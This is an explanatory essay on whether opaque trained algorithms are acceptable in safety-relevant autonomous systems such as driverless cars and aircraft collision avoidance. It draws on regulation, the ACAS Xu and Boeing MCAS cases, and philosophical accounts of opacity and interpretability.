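# Unexplained algorithms in safety-relevant autonomous systems: whether they are acceptable, and what "explainable" can mean

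## Autonomous systems, their software and what counts as acceptable risk

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts for some time without a person approving each action. Examples include driverless taxis, unmanned aircraft that avoid other traffic by themselves, and software agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. Engineers used to write the decision software for such machines by hand. They now train much of it on data, and the resulting software can work well even though nobody, including its designers, can fully explain why it produces a particular output. This lack of explanation is usually called opacity, and it takes several forms.

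A system is safety-relevant if its wrong behaviour can contribute to injury or death. A film recommender is not safety-relevant, although an opaque one raises other concerns. Whether people may use opaque software in safety-relevant systems is a question for engineers and regulators, and also for philosophers, because the answer depends on when trust is justified.

### Hazards, limits and the case for safety

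*ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for its own staff, defines a hazard as something that can cause adverse effects, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, together with a measure of that harm. For example, a worker in Great Britain has a less than one in 100,000 chance of dying in an accident at work each year. A moving driverless car is a hazard however good its software is, but the software affects the risk.

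Software can lead to an injury when a part malfunctions, or when everything works as built but the car still misses a pedestrian in fog. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rule for driverless vehicles, covers both cases and treats them separately. With trained software, the second case is harder to deal with because no component has broken and no warning light comes on.

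Developers limit risk partly by restricting an automated system to an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it may operate. This domain can be very narrow. For cars that park themselves, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) assumes parking areas only and sets a top speed of 30 km/h. Guidance from the University of York asks a developer to show that the vehicle is safe inside its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. It can do this by handing over to a human driver or by minimising the risk, which usually means stopping.

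All of this goes into a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ..." that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The top claim might be that a taxi is safe enough to carry passengers in one city by day. Smaller claims about cameras, brakes and training data support the top claim, and each must be backed by test results or records.

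### The training algorithm, the model and the machine

In public debate, "the algorithm" can mean the procedure that trains a model, the model itself, or the whole machine, and explaining one of these does not explain the others.

A training algorithm is a procedure for producing a model. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the standard one for neural networks. The network starts with random parameters, so its first answers are poor. A loss function expresses the size of its errors as a number. The algorithm calculates how each parameter contributed to that number, shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Engineers understand this method well, and it can be described in a page.

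The training algorithm adjusts the numbers in a formula, and the trained model is that formula with the final numbers fixed. Nobody chose those numbers individually. A person can know the training algorithm perfectly and still have no idea what the model will do with a given photograph.

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish between the model, the component (the model plus the computing platform it runs on) and the system, which also includes sensors, people and actuators (the parts that move something). Their pedestrian example shows how a safety requirement changes from system to component to model. The car must not hit people at a crossing. The object-detection component must therefore identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. The model only draws boxes on images, so its requirement is that no box be more than 10% larger in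 any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

Safety can also come from the parts around the model. Hawkins and colleagues accept that less needs to be proved about the model if a component without machine learning, such as a simple radar brake, compensates for a missed detection. Human oversight also counts, although people tend to trust automation too much. The human role can be small. Under the EU's 2022 regulation, an operator on board or at a remote site may order the vehicle to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre while it is stationary, but may not drive it.

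### Four kinds of decision logic

Aircraft collision avoidance is a useful comparison because engineers have implemented it with hand-written rules, with a computed table and with a neural network.

TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that airliners have carried for decades, runs on hand-written rules made up of conditions and thresholds. For example, if another aircraft is within a certain distance and approaching faster than a certain speed, the system tells the pilot to climb. An engineer can trace how a sensor reading leads to the advice, and can often ask whoever set a threshold why they chose that value. But there are many rules and they interact, so even someone who has read every line may not foresee what the rules do together.

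ACAS Xu, a newer system for unmanned aircraft, replaces the rules with a table. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move and put a price on collisions and on needless alerts. A computer then calculated a score for every action in every situation, by a method known as dynamic programming:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q is the score of taking action a in situation s, R is the immediate reward or penalty, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sum covers every situation that may follow, assuming the best action a′ each time. In the version that Julian and colleagues describe, seven variables define a situation, including the distance to the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advice. The five possible actions are to carry on, or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. That makes 120 million situations with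 five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up more than two gigabytes. In flight the system finds the entries nearest to its sensor readings and picks the action with the best score.

A reader can look up any situation in the table and see exactly what the aircraft will do, but the entries don't include reasons. Those are in the model of flight and the penalties the designers set, which are short enough to read. Engineers can also check a table exhaustively. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, recoded five tables of nearly 90 million situations each without altering any of the advice, and confirmed that every situation leads to exactly one piece of advice. The recoding also suggested that the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has little influence on the advice, which nobody would notice by reading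 through the entries.

Two gigabytes is too much for the computers in certified avionics, so Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the table in 2.4 megabytes. The set that researchers most often use has 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and passes on the result if it is positive. Each network has 13,305 adjustable numbers, which makes about 600,000 in all. A person who opens one sees columns of decimals. Anyone with patience could work through the arithmetic for a single encounter, but there is no entry to look up and no line that contains the instruction to turn left. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) add in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that a model's structure may not match the features a human would use, so inspecting it may not help a person understand it. The networks that process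 camera images in cars are far larger than these.

The networks imitate the tables imperfectly, and measurements of the gap differ. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables and found agreement in 92 to 99% of the situations where the aircraft should carry on, but only 57 to 70% of those where it should turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94% agreement on turns, using a training method that penalises the network for ranking the wrong action first. The two groups used tables of different sizes, which may explain part of the difference. In simulations of millions of encounters, Julian and colleagues' network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, apparently because it smooths over the jumps between neighbouring entries.

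A language model acting as an agent is also a neural network, trained first to predict text. A surrounding program gives it a goal and a description of the situation, and the model writes its next step as text. The program carries out any command in that text and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats. A person who inspects the model's billions of weights learns even less from them than from those of the aircraft network. But they can also read the instructions, the commands and often a reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes as its reasoning before or while it acts. This trace is not necessarily faithful, meaning that it may not describe what actually produced the action.

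None of the four requires general AI, a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, including understanding the person it talks to.

### Acceptable to whom, and by what standard

Calling a system acceptable means that somebody has judged it fit for a stated use, against a stated standard of risk, on stated evidence. Under the EU's 2022 regulation, the approval authority makes this judgment, and the use might be carrying passengers on a fixed route. The risk must be no higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The evidence consists of the manufacturer's documents, an audit, tests and a system for in-service reporting. If the authority is satisfied, it deems the remaining risk acceptable, but the manufacturer stays responsible for that risk.

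Whether the aircraft networks are acceptable depends on the standard used to judge them. A network that matches the certified table in 57% of the situations calling for a turn fails badly if the standard is agreement with the table. In simulated encounters, however, a network from Julian and colleagues performed better than the table on most measures.

For cars, the most common yardstick is a human driver. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which require driving that matches or exceeds that of a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The January draft had asked for the level of a "competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) records. That is a stricter standard than the average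 driver. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers in a district cause four injury crashes per million kilometres on average, and that the competent and careful ones cause two. A machine that causes three is safer than the average driver there but falls short of the draft's standard. The draft relies on the safety case rather than on one number that every car must reach, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley.

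The test in British safety law is instead whether the owner of the risk could reasonably do more, however well humans perform the same task. Risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", and the owner may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1m to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than it saves. HSE says outright that accidents will sometimes happen even where the owner has done enough. A car could be safer than the most careful drivers and still fail this test if its maker had left out a £50 sensor that would have prevented a tenth of its crashes.

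Aviation sets a ceiling on failures per hour. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), classes a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must be so unlikely that none is expected during the working life of all aircraft of that type. For one category of vertical-take-off aircraft, the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European rules allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and one minor failure in a thousand. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would log 90 million hours. At the billion-hour rate, the whole fleet would average 0.09 catastrophic failures of a given kind over those 30 years.

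The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing vehicles. At that limit, ten thousand taxis each working 3,000 hours a year would cause about three deaths a year. Manufacturers may use other measures to argue that their vehicles are safe enough. Failure rates also suit some parts better than others. Engineers can estimate how often a pump wears out, but a neural network that gives bad advice in a particular part of the sky will give it every time an aircraft arrives there, so its failure rate depends on how often aircraft do.

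### Who asks for an explanation, and of what

An explanation is an answer to a why-question, given to a particular person for a purpose. McDermid and colleagues list eight groups who may want one, including insurers and courts, and distinguish explanations of a single output from explanations of the whole model. The table adapts their scheme to the five people who matter most for autonomous systems.

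| Who asks | The question | What the answer must cover, and when |
|---|---|---|
| User | Why is the car handing control back to me, and what should I do? | One decision, as it happens |
| Designer | Why does the model get these cases wrong, and what would fix it? | Single outputs and the whole model, throughout development |
| Regulator | Will it behave as the manufacturer claims, everywhere it may operate? | The whole model, before approval, with checks in service |
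| Investigator | What caused this crash, and could it happen again in other vehicles? | One event, afterwards, and then the whole model |
| Injured person | Why did this happen to me, and who answers for it? | One event, afterwards |

An explanation that helps one person can be useless to another. For example, a chart showing which parts of an image most affected the output may help a designer, but a passenger with two seconds to take the wheel cannot use it.

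The injured person wants a justification as well as a cause. McDermid and colleagues point out that technical methods can show which features weighed heavily in a model's output, but not that this weighting was right. People have to provide that justification. For instance, a car's developers may have tuned its detector to accept many false alarms so that it misses fewer pedestrians, and they decided how many false alarms were acceptable.

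## In what sense autonomous software is opaque to users and designers

People often say that nobody understands trained software, neither those who use it nor those who build it. Written out as an argument, the claim has three premises and two conclusions:

1. To understand a program, a person must be able to survey the steps that matter to its output.
2. A trained network has too many steps for anyone to survey, and no step means anything on its own.
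3. So the network's designers do not understand it.
4. Users know less about it than its designers do.
5. So it is opaque to both.

The conclusion is true for some systems. But the argument relies on the assumptions that understanding depends on counting steps and that designers always know more than users, and neither fits real cases well.

### What a person would have to survey

The idea of surveying steps comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Paul Humphreys, whose work started the discussion, wrote in 2004 that many simulations are opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of their steps. Under his more exact definition of 2009, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

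By this definition, a car's software can be opaque to its passenger but not to its engineer, though the engineer may need a month of study to understand it. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" can refer either to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people dealing with the system. Essential opacity connects the two senses, because a process that no human could ever fully know is opaque to everybody. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes this kind of claim about advanced AI.

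Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles which elements are relevant. Beisbart writes about climate simulations, but the same problem arises for self-driving cars. A driving network can be described coarsely as doing one thing, turning camera images into a steering angle. Its engineers know that element, so under this description the network would not be opaque. The network can also be described in finer detail as performing an enormous number of multiplications. Nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

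Counting steps can also rank systems wrongly. The ACAS Xu table holds about a thousand times as many numbers as the networks that imitate it, yet the table is easier to understand. To produce a single piece of advice, though, the table needs only one look-up, while a network needs 13,000 multiplications. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds could work out the network's advice in 36 hours but still would not know the reason for it.

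In 2018, the philosophers Durán and Formanek tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque if people cannot check by hand that it is correct. Beisbart answers with a thought experiment about Susan, a super-scientist who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still not grasp how one step led to another, or be able to work out what would have happened if one of the values had been different.

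Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Someone who understands why an outcome arose can also work out what would have happened under slightly different conditions and what would have produced a slightly different outcome.

For a car, a better test of understanding than counting steps is whether an engineer can predict its behaviour without having to run the software. Suppose a car brakes for a cyclist. An engineer who understands why can say whether it would also have braked at dusk, or if the cyclist had been a metre further to the left.

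### Programs that nobody understood before neural networks

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described large, incomprehensible programs that teams of programmers had written by hand over many years. Programmers patched them whenever something went wrong, and the patches accumulated. By the time an organisation depended on such a program, many of the original programmers had left, and no individual or small team could explain how it worked. Weizenbaum worried that people would go on using these programs to make decisions although nobody could take responsibility for what the programs did.

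Unlike the weights of a trained network, each line of those programs had an author, who presumably had a reason for it. But having a reason for each line does not guarantee that anyone understands the whole program. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes the same problem in climate models. Modellers join separate models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, then add "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory. Enough kludges can change what the program computes, so a tidy description of the model may no longer be true of the code.

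Philosophers disagree about whether developers could avoid this opacity. Newman, in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, blames developers who neglect good software engineering and leave programs that are hard to maintain. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from anyone's limitations or bad practice. Newman's diagnosis fits Weizenbaum's programs well, because better records and cleaner code would have helped. It fits neural networks less well, because a developer can document every line of the code that trains and runs a network without explaining what its millions of weights do.

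### Secrecy, lack of skill, scale and the open road

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity, which differ in who lacks understanding and what would help.

Autonomous software can be opaque to the public because insiders keep information about it secret. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that regulators have withheld safety data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which the Netherlands approved in the spring of 2026 and has since pushed the rest of the EU to adopt. Regulators could end this secrecy by publishing the data. The public would then know more about how often the system fails, but not why it made a particular turn.

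Even when nothing is secret, software is opaque to people who lack the skill to read it. The family of someone killed in a crash could receive the complete source code and not understand it. They could hire an expert, or a court could appoint one.

The third form, the mismatch of scale, remains even when an expert has full access. Burrell attributes it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way humans reason. The training algorithm does not favour weights that correspond to things people have words for. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats this form as a variant of Humphreys's epistemic opacity. The five-line argument is also about this form, because more openness or more training for engineers would not remove it.

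Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, adds another kind of opacity, which arises when behaviour emerges from interaction with an open physical environment, and uses it to analyse how the EU approves driverless vehicles. For example, a fleet of driverless taxis might always stop for anyone who steps off the kerb. Residents would notice within weeks and no longer wait for a gap in the traffic. Delivery riders would begin to cut in front, and every evening the taxis would block the same junction. An engineer could read every rule in the software without foreseeing the blockage, because it also depends on how people respond to the taxis.

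This opacity can arise without any neural network, and the residents would probably see the problem before the engineers did. Kroll (2018) gives a similar example from social media in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, where activists and scholars of journalism may have found it easier than programmers to foresee fake news. So although users know less than designers about the code, they do not always know less about how it behaves.

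### Three levels of transparency

Creel leaves secrecy and lack of skill aside and asks what a skilled person with full access can know. There are three possibilities:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what the program did on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

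Software can be transparent in its algorithm, its code or a particular run without being transparent in the other two. When cosmic rays corrupt the data in a balloon-borne telescope, the algorithm and the code may both be correct, and scientists will find the fault only by examining that particular run. Structural transparency also takes more than the ability to read code. Cosmologists used two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, without noticing coding errors that came to light only when a team compared the packages' results. *Seeing without knowing*, by Ananny and Crawford, criticises the broader habit of assuming that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it.

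The levels separate the aircraft systems described earlier. The table shows what an expert with full access could know about each.

| System | Which rule turns inputs into advice? | How does the code carry it out? | What happened on one flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II (hand-written rules) | Each rule, but their combined effect only in part | Known | Known, if the inputs were recorded |
| ACAS Xu (computed table) | Pick the action with the best score; the scores come from a short model of flight | Known: it looks up the entry | Known, if the inputs were recorded |
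| Network that imitates the table | The rule that trained it, but not the rule it learned | Every multiplication, but not what each contributes | Known, if the inputs were recorded |

The last column is the same for all three. With good records, an investigator can replay a neural network's calculation as exactly as a table look-up, so an accident recorder does not reduce the opacity that is specific to networks. Creel also warns that tracing one calculation is not the same as understanding the whole program. A program might have one path that is easy to follow, such as the one that leads straight to an error message, and be incomprehensible everywhere else.

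### Hand-written software that surprises its pilots

Software can be opaque even when engineers write its rules themselves instead of training it, and airliner cockpits are good evidence of this. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) drew on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies of crews working with automatic flight systems. Pilots' typical questions included "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

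Woods and Sarter define an automation surprise as a situation in which the automatic system surprises the crew by acting or failing to act. The risk is greatest when three conditions coincide: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew does not fully understand how the system works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. For example, a pilot may enter a setting without realising that it also changes the mode, and notice nothing wrong until the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend. Crews usually discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement rather than from the displays, which may leave little time to recover.

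The number of modes contributes to the opacity. A typical airliner may have about 25 modes for thrust, direction and altitude, according to Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). Some pilots wrongly assumed that all vertical navigation modes always take their target altitude from the flight plan.

Designers and pilots described the same events very differently. Woods and Sarter paraphrase designers as replying that the system had "performed as designed" and was "logical to us". Both groups could be right, because the designers knew the rules, while the pilots could not work out what the rules would do in their situation. A list of every step would not have helped the pilots much. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* distinguishes the intricacies of the engineering, which pilots do not need, from how the system interacts with its environment, which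 they must know.

A very simple piece of software had far worse consequences in the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions these pushed the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS moves the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down if the autopilot is off, the flaps are fully retracted and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air exceeds a threshold that depends on speed. Pilots can stop or reverse this with a switch, but if the measured angle is still too high five seconds later, MCAS does it again.

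The angle came from a sensor that gave wrong readings on two flights. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew had retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few pushes, which they countered only partly, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the two sensors' readings differed by 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

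The pilots had little chance of understanding MCAS. According to Flying, Boeing gave them no specific training on it because it assumed they would recognise a malfunction as a familiar stabiliser fault. Secrecy is the closest of Burrell's forms of opacity, but it does not fit exactly, because Boeing assumed that pilots did not need the information. The pilots of the previous flight on the same Lion Air aircraft faced the same sensor fault. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, adjusted it by hand and landed safely. A crew could therefore respond correctly without understanding MCAS, but Boeing had assumed that trained crews would do so promptly.

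Boeing could read every line of MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, but misjudged how pilots would respond if it activated wrongly. Its engineers tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. They did not simulate the sensor failure, which in real flight also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. Without those distractions, they rated an unwanted activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The NTSB found that the assumptions behind the certification did not match what the crews of the two crashed aircraft experienced.

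The MCAS software was therefore transparent to Boeing at the functional and structural levels, but its behaviour in combination with a broken sensor and a busy crew was not. Eriksson describes a similar opacity on the road. The five-line argument does not cover this case, because MCAS has few steps and each of them is meaningful.

### When the makers cannot find the rule either

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that maps sensor data directly to driving decisions. If a car with separate detection and planning stages fails to brake for a pedestrian, engineers can check whether the detector missed the pedestrian or the planner chose badly. The designers of an end-to-end model have not specified any part of it where engineers could check whether it detected the pedestrian.

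If such a car brakes hard on an empty road just before a bridge, its makers can use the camera images, the weights and the code to replay the event and calculate the response of every unit. According to Creel's account of deep networks, they could predict the network's result from an image in this way and still not know why it gave that result, how much each unit contributed, or why another network trained for the same task behaves differently. In Creel's terms, the makers lack functional transparency.

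The makers can experiment by removing the bridge's shadow from the images. If the car no longer brakes, the shadow probably mattered. But that result covers only one shadow on one road. The network might respond to any dark band across the lane, or only to a dark band with a bright strip beyond it, and the makers would need more experiments to find out which. By Beisbart's test they have made progress, since they can now predict a few similar cases.

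In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a paper on medical AI, Grote (2023) names three causes of this opacity. Deep networks have a great many parameters, their designers usually build in no explicit knowledge of the subject, and many networks are non-linear, which means that the effect of one input can depend on all the others. For example, a shadow that is harmless on a dry road may cause a car to brake on a wet one. Engineers therefore cannot rely on studying the shadow, the speed and the wet road separately and adding up their effects.

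For end-to-end driving, the argument's first conclusion is true, but only partly because of the number of steps. The makers do not understand the network, because they cannot infer what it would do in similar scenes. The passenger usually knows even less, but someone who takes the same route every morning may predict the car's behaviour at a particular junction better than an engineer who has never been there.

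### Kroll's objection that inscrutability is a choice

Kroll argues that no software is inscrutable. People build a system for a purpose, and before using it they decide that it is fit for that purpose. They must have reasons for that decision, which others can examine. Calling a machine incomprehensible is, for Kroll, a category error, because it directs attention to the mechanism and away from the people who chose to use it. Kroll attributes opacity to the power those people have over everyone else.

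One of the two ways to understand a system in this sense is through its goals and design. An outsider can ask what the requirements were, who set them, and which alternatives the developers rejected and why. Aircraft engineers, for example, start from properties that must always hold. One such property is that when a pilot moves a control, the aircraft responds in a certain way, so the engineers require several actuators in case one fails. Anyone who knows this understands why the extra actuators are there, without having to explain each of their movements.

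The other way is through inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll's example is an audit by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an arrested person will be arrested again. COMPAS wrongly rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. ProPublica did not need to know how the program calculated its scores to discover this.

Kroll is sceptical of explanations for individual outputs because they can be "just-so" stories that make a wrong answer sound plausible, and people already tend to believe machines too readily. He accepts that learned models are generally hard to understand as mechanisms. But if developers apply a learning algorithm to data without considering what it ought to capture, he thinks they have chosen to make the system hard to understand, perhaps out of laziness. If this leads to harm that more responsible behaviour could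 have avoided, he would call it malpractice. He says the same about complexity, and points to aviation, where complex systems still come with robust guarantees of safety.

Kroll's paper came out on 15 October 2018, two weeks before the Lion Air crash. The timing is unfortunate for his example, but the crash supports much of his argument. Boeing had written down its assumptions about pilots, and a reviewer could have asked whether the simulator tests included a faulty sensor and its warnings without having to understand machine intelligence. People also chose not to train pilots on MCAS, and calling the system too complex to understand would only have protected the people who made that choice.

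The objection is weaker when we ask what a system will do in a new scene. Suppose a driverless car comes across two people carrying a mirror over the road at dusk. Its purpose is to carry passengers without hitting anyone, so it ought to stop. The design documents may show that the training data included few mirrors, which is a reason to worry. The test records may show that the car stops for pedestrians 99.9% of the time in scenes like those on which it was tested. An engineer who knows all this still cannot tell whether the car will stop for these two people, because the mirror reflects an empty road into its cameras.

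This gap matters in practice. Grote describes a study of networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The networks were accurate and their purpose was clear, but many relied on text printed on the image, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders rather than signs of disease. A hospital that knew only their purpose and accuracy would have expected them to work on its own patients, whose X-rays might have different text printed on them.

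Kroll could reply that this is what careful validation is for. He gives a similar example of a credit model that scores borrowers by the quality of their clothes. He says reviewers should reject it because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. But reviewers can only object to the use of clothes, or of the printed text, once they know the model uses them. To find that out, they need either insight into the mechanism or a test that happens to vary the right feature. Kroll concedes that it can be hard to understand at the design stage how a system will interact with the world, and that audits may not uncover its mechanism.

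Engineers who know the design can predict behaviour in new scenes where the designers have enforced a property. If a separate limiter holds a self-parking car to 30 km/h, they can be confident that the car will not exceed that speed in a scene nobody imagined, provided the limiter works. Likewise, engineers can check every situation in the ACAS Xu table. But nobody can list every scene on a public road, and "stop for people" is much harder to enforce than a speed limit, because the car must first recognise a person.

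Kroll is right that nobody is forced to put an incomprehensible model in a vehicle, but a comprehensible one can be impractical. The ACAS Xu table, for example, was open to inspection but too large for certified avionics. Some car developers are still trying to do without learned models. The Belgian company Aidoptation won the EU's first permit to test a car that drives itself on motorways at 120 km/h. According to Popa (2026), in *EU's first Level 4 self-driving highway test*, the company uses deterministic models instead of AI. A permit to test does not show that the car can match one with a trained network. "Deterministic" also means only that the same input always produces the same output, which was true of MCAS too.

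## What "interpretable" and "explainable" mean when applied to an algorithm

Suppose a driverless car brakes hard when a plastic bag drifts into its lane, and the van behind hits the car. Asked why the car braked, an engineer might say that the detector gave the bag a score of 0.4 for "pedestrian" and that the car brakes for anything above 0.3. A manager might say that the company chose 0.3 so that its cars would overlook fewer pedestrians. A bystander might say that the wind blew the bag into the lane. All three answers are true, but none would satisfy everyone who asked.

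People who call an algorithm interpretable or explainable may mean any of these things, and they also use the words differently. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical software, uses "explainability" as the umbrella term. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* uses "interpretability" instead and treats explanations as tools for reaching it. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) attribute the confusion to separate communities that want different things when they ask an AI "Why?".

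*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain a system to a person, or to present it in terms that the person can understand. Like Humphreys's definition of opacity, this one depends on who the person is.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think some systems don't need to be interpretable. One of their examples is aircraft collision avoidance, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the solutions in use. In their view, the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, which they distinguish from uncertainty. If a radar measures the distance to a bag to within 10 cm, engineers can include that error in their calculations. But nobody can list every harmless object that might drift across a road, or calculate how much the list leaves out.

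### Running the model, naming its parts and knowing how it was trained

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides interpretability into several notions that a model can satisfy separately. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can work through every calculation from the model's inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. If the car followed a single rule, such as "brake for any object in the lane that is taller than 40 cm and less than 30 metres away", the van driver could check its decision by measuring the object's height and distance. A large neural network that processes camera images performs too many calculations for anyone to work through.

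A large model can need little work to produce one output. A decision tree can have thousands of branches, but each decision may pass through only a dozen. Similarly, the ACAS Xu table needs only one look-up. Lipton denies that any type of model is interpretable in itself, because an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning. A self-driving car whose software runs in separate stages is partly decomposable. Engineers can see, for example, that the detector classified a bag as a pedestrian, that the tracker predicted it would stay in the lane, and that the planner selected braking. The parts inside the detector don't have obvious meanings.

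People can misread even the parts of a model that have clear names. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The weight for vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who saw only a positive weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu.

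The third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training method. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best solution, even on a new dataset. They have no such guarantee for deep networks. To fix the car, its makers could add 10,000 pictures of plastic bags and retrain the network, but they could not prove beforehand that it would stop braking for bags, or that it would still brake for a child in a white raincoat.

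Linear models are more transparent than deep networks in this last sense, but not always in the others. To match a network's accuracy, they often need inputs so heavily processed that they no longer mean much to a person. Lipton notes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. A driver who brakes for a bag can still say that she mistook it for a child, though she cannot describe what happened in her brain.

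### Explanations after the event

The driver's remark is a post-hoc explanation, an account given afterwards that need not describe the mechanism. A car maker could produce several kinds for the bag:

- a line of text on the passenger's screen, such as "Braking for pedestrian"
- a saliency map, which is a heat map of the pixels that would most affect the output if they changed
- the training images that the network treats as most similar, perhaps of children in pale coats
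- a counterfactual, such as "the car would not have braked if the bag had been 20 cm lower"
- a simple stand-in model that imitates the network for scenes very close to this one.

To build the stand-in, engineers make many copies of the scene, hide different patches in each, and record how strongly the network would brake. They then fit a weighted sum to the results. The patches with the largest weights seem to have mattered most.

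All five explanations are local because they concern a single braking event. A global explanation would cover the whole model, for instance "the car brakes for anything pale, upright and moving sideways". Inferring a global explanation from a local one is risky. According to Lipton, moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map.

An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. Lipton describes a game-playing program with a second model that puts its strategy into words. The developers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its sentences may sound right without describing how the program chose its moves. If a car maker did the same with human drivers' comments, the screen might show "Braking for pedestrian" even when the network had reacted to the bag's shadow.

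An explanation can also predict the outputs well without being faithful to the calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of models that predict whether someone will be arrested again. Most use age and criminal record, but not race. Because both correlate with race in the data, a stand-in model could predict the outputs fairly accurately from race, which would misrepresent how the original model calculates them. In the car example, a stand-in might learn that the car brakes hard on windy days, when there are more bags about, although the car's network receives no information about wind.

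Rudin adds that a stand-in can never be perfectly faithful, since one that matched the original completely could replace it. A stand-in that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%. This is a strong argument against stand-ins but a weaker one against counterfactuals, because engineers can lower the bag in the recorded images and run the car's own network again. The result is true of that network, though only for that one change.

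Rudin objects that saliency maps leave too much out. In one of her examples, the heat map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the one explaining why it might show a flute. Likewise, if a network classifies a bag as a person, a map that highlights the bag shows which part of the image the network used, but not why it classified the bag that way.

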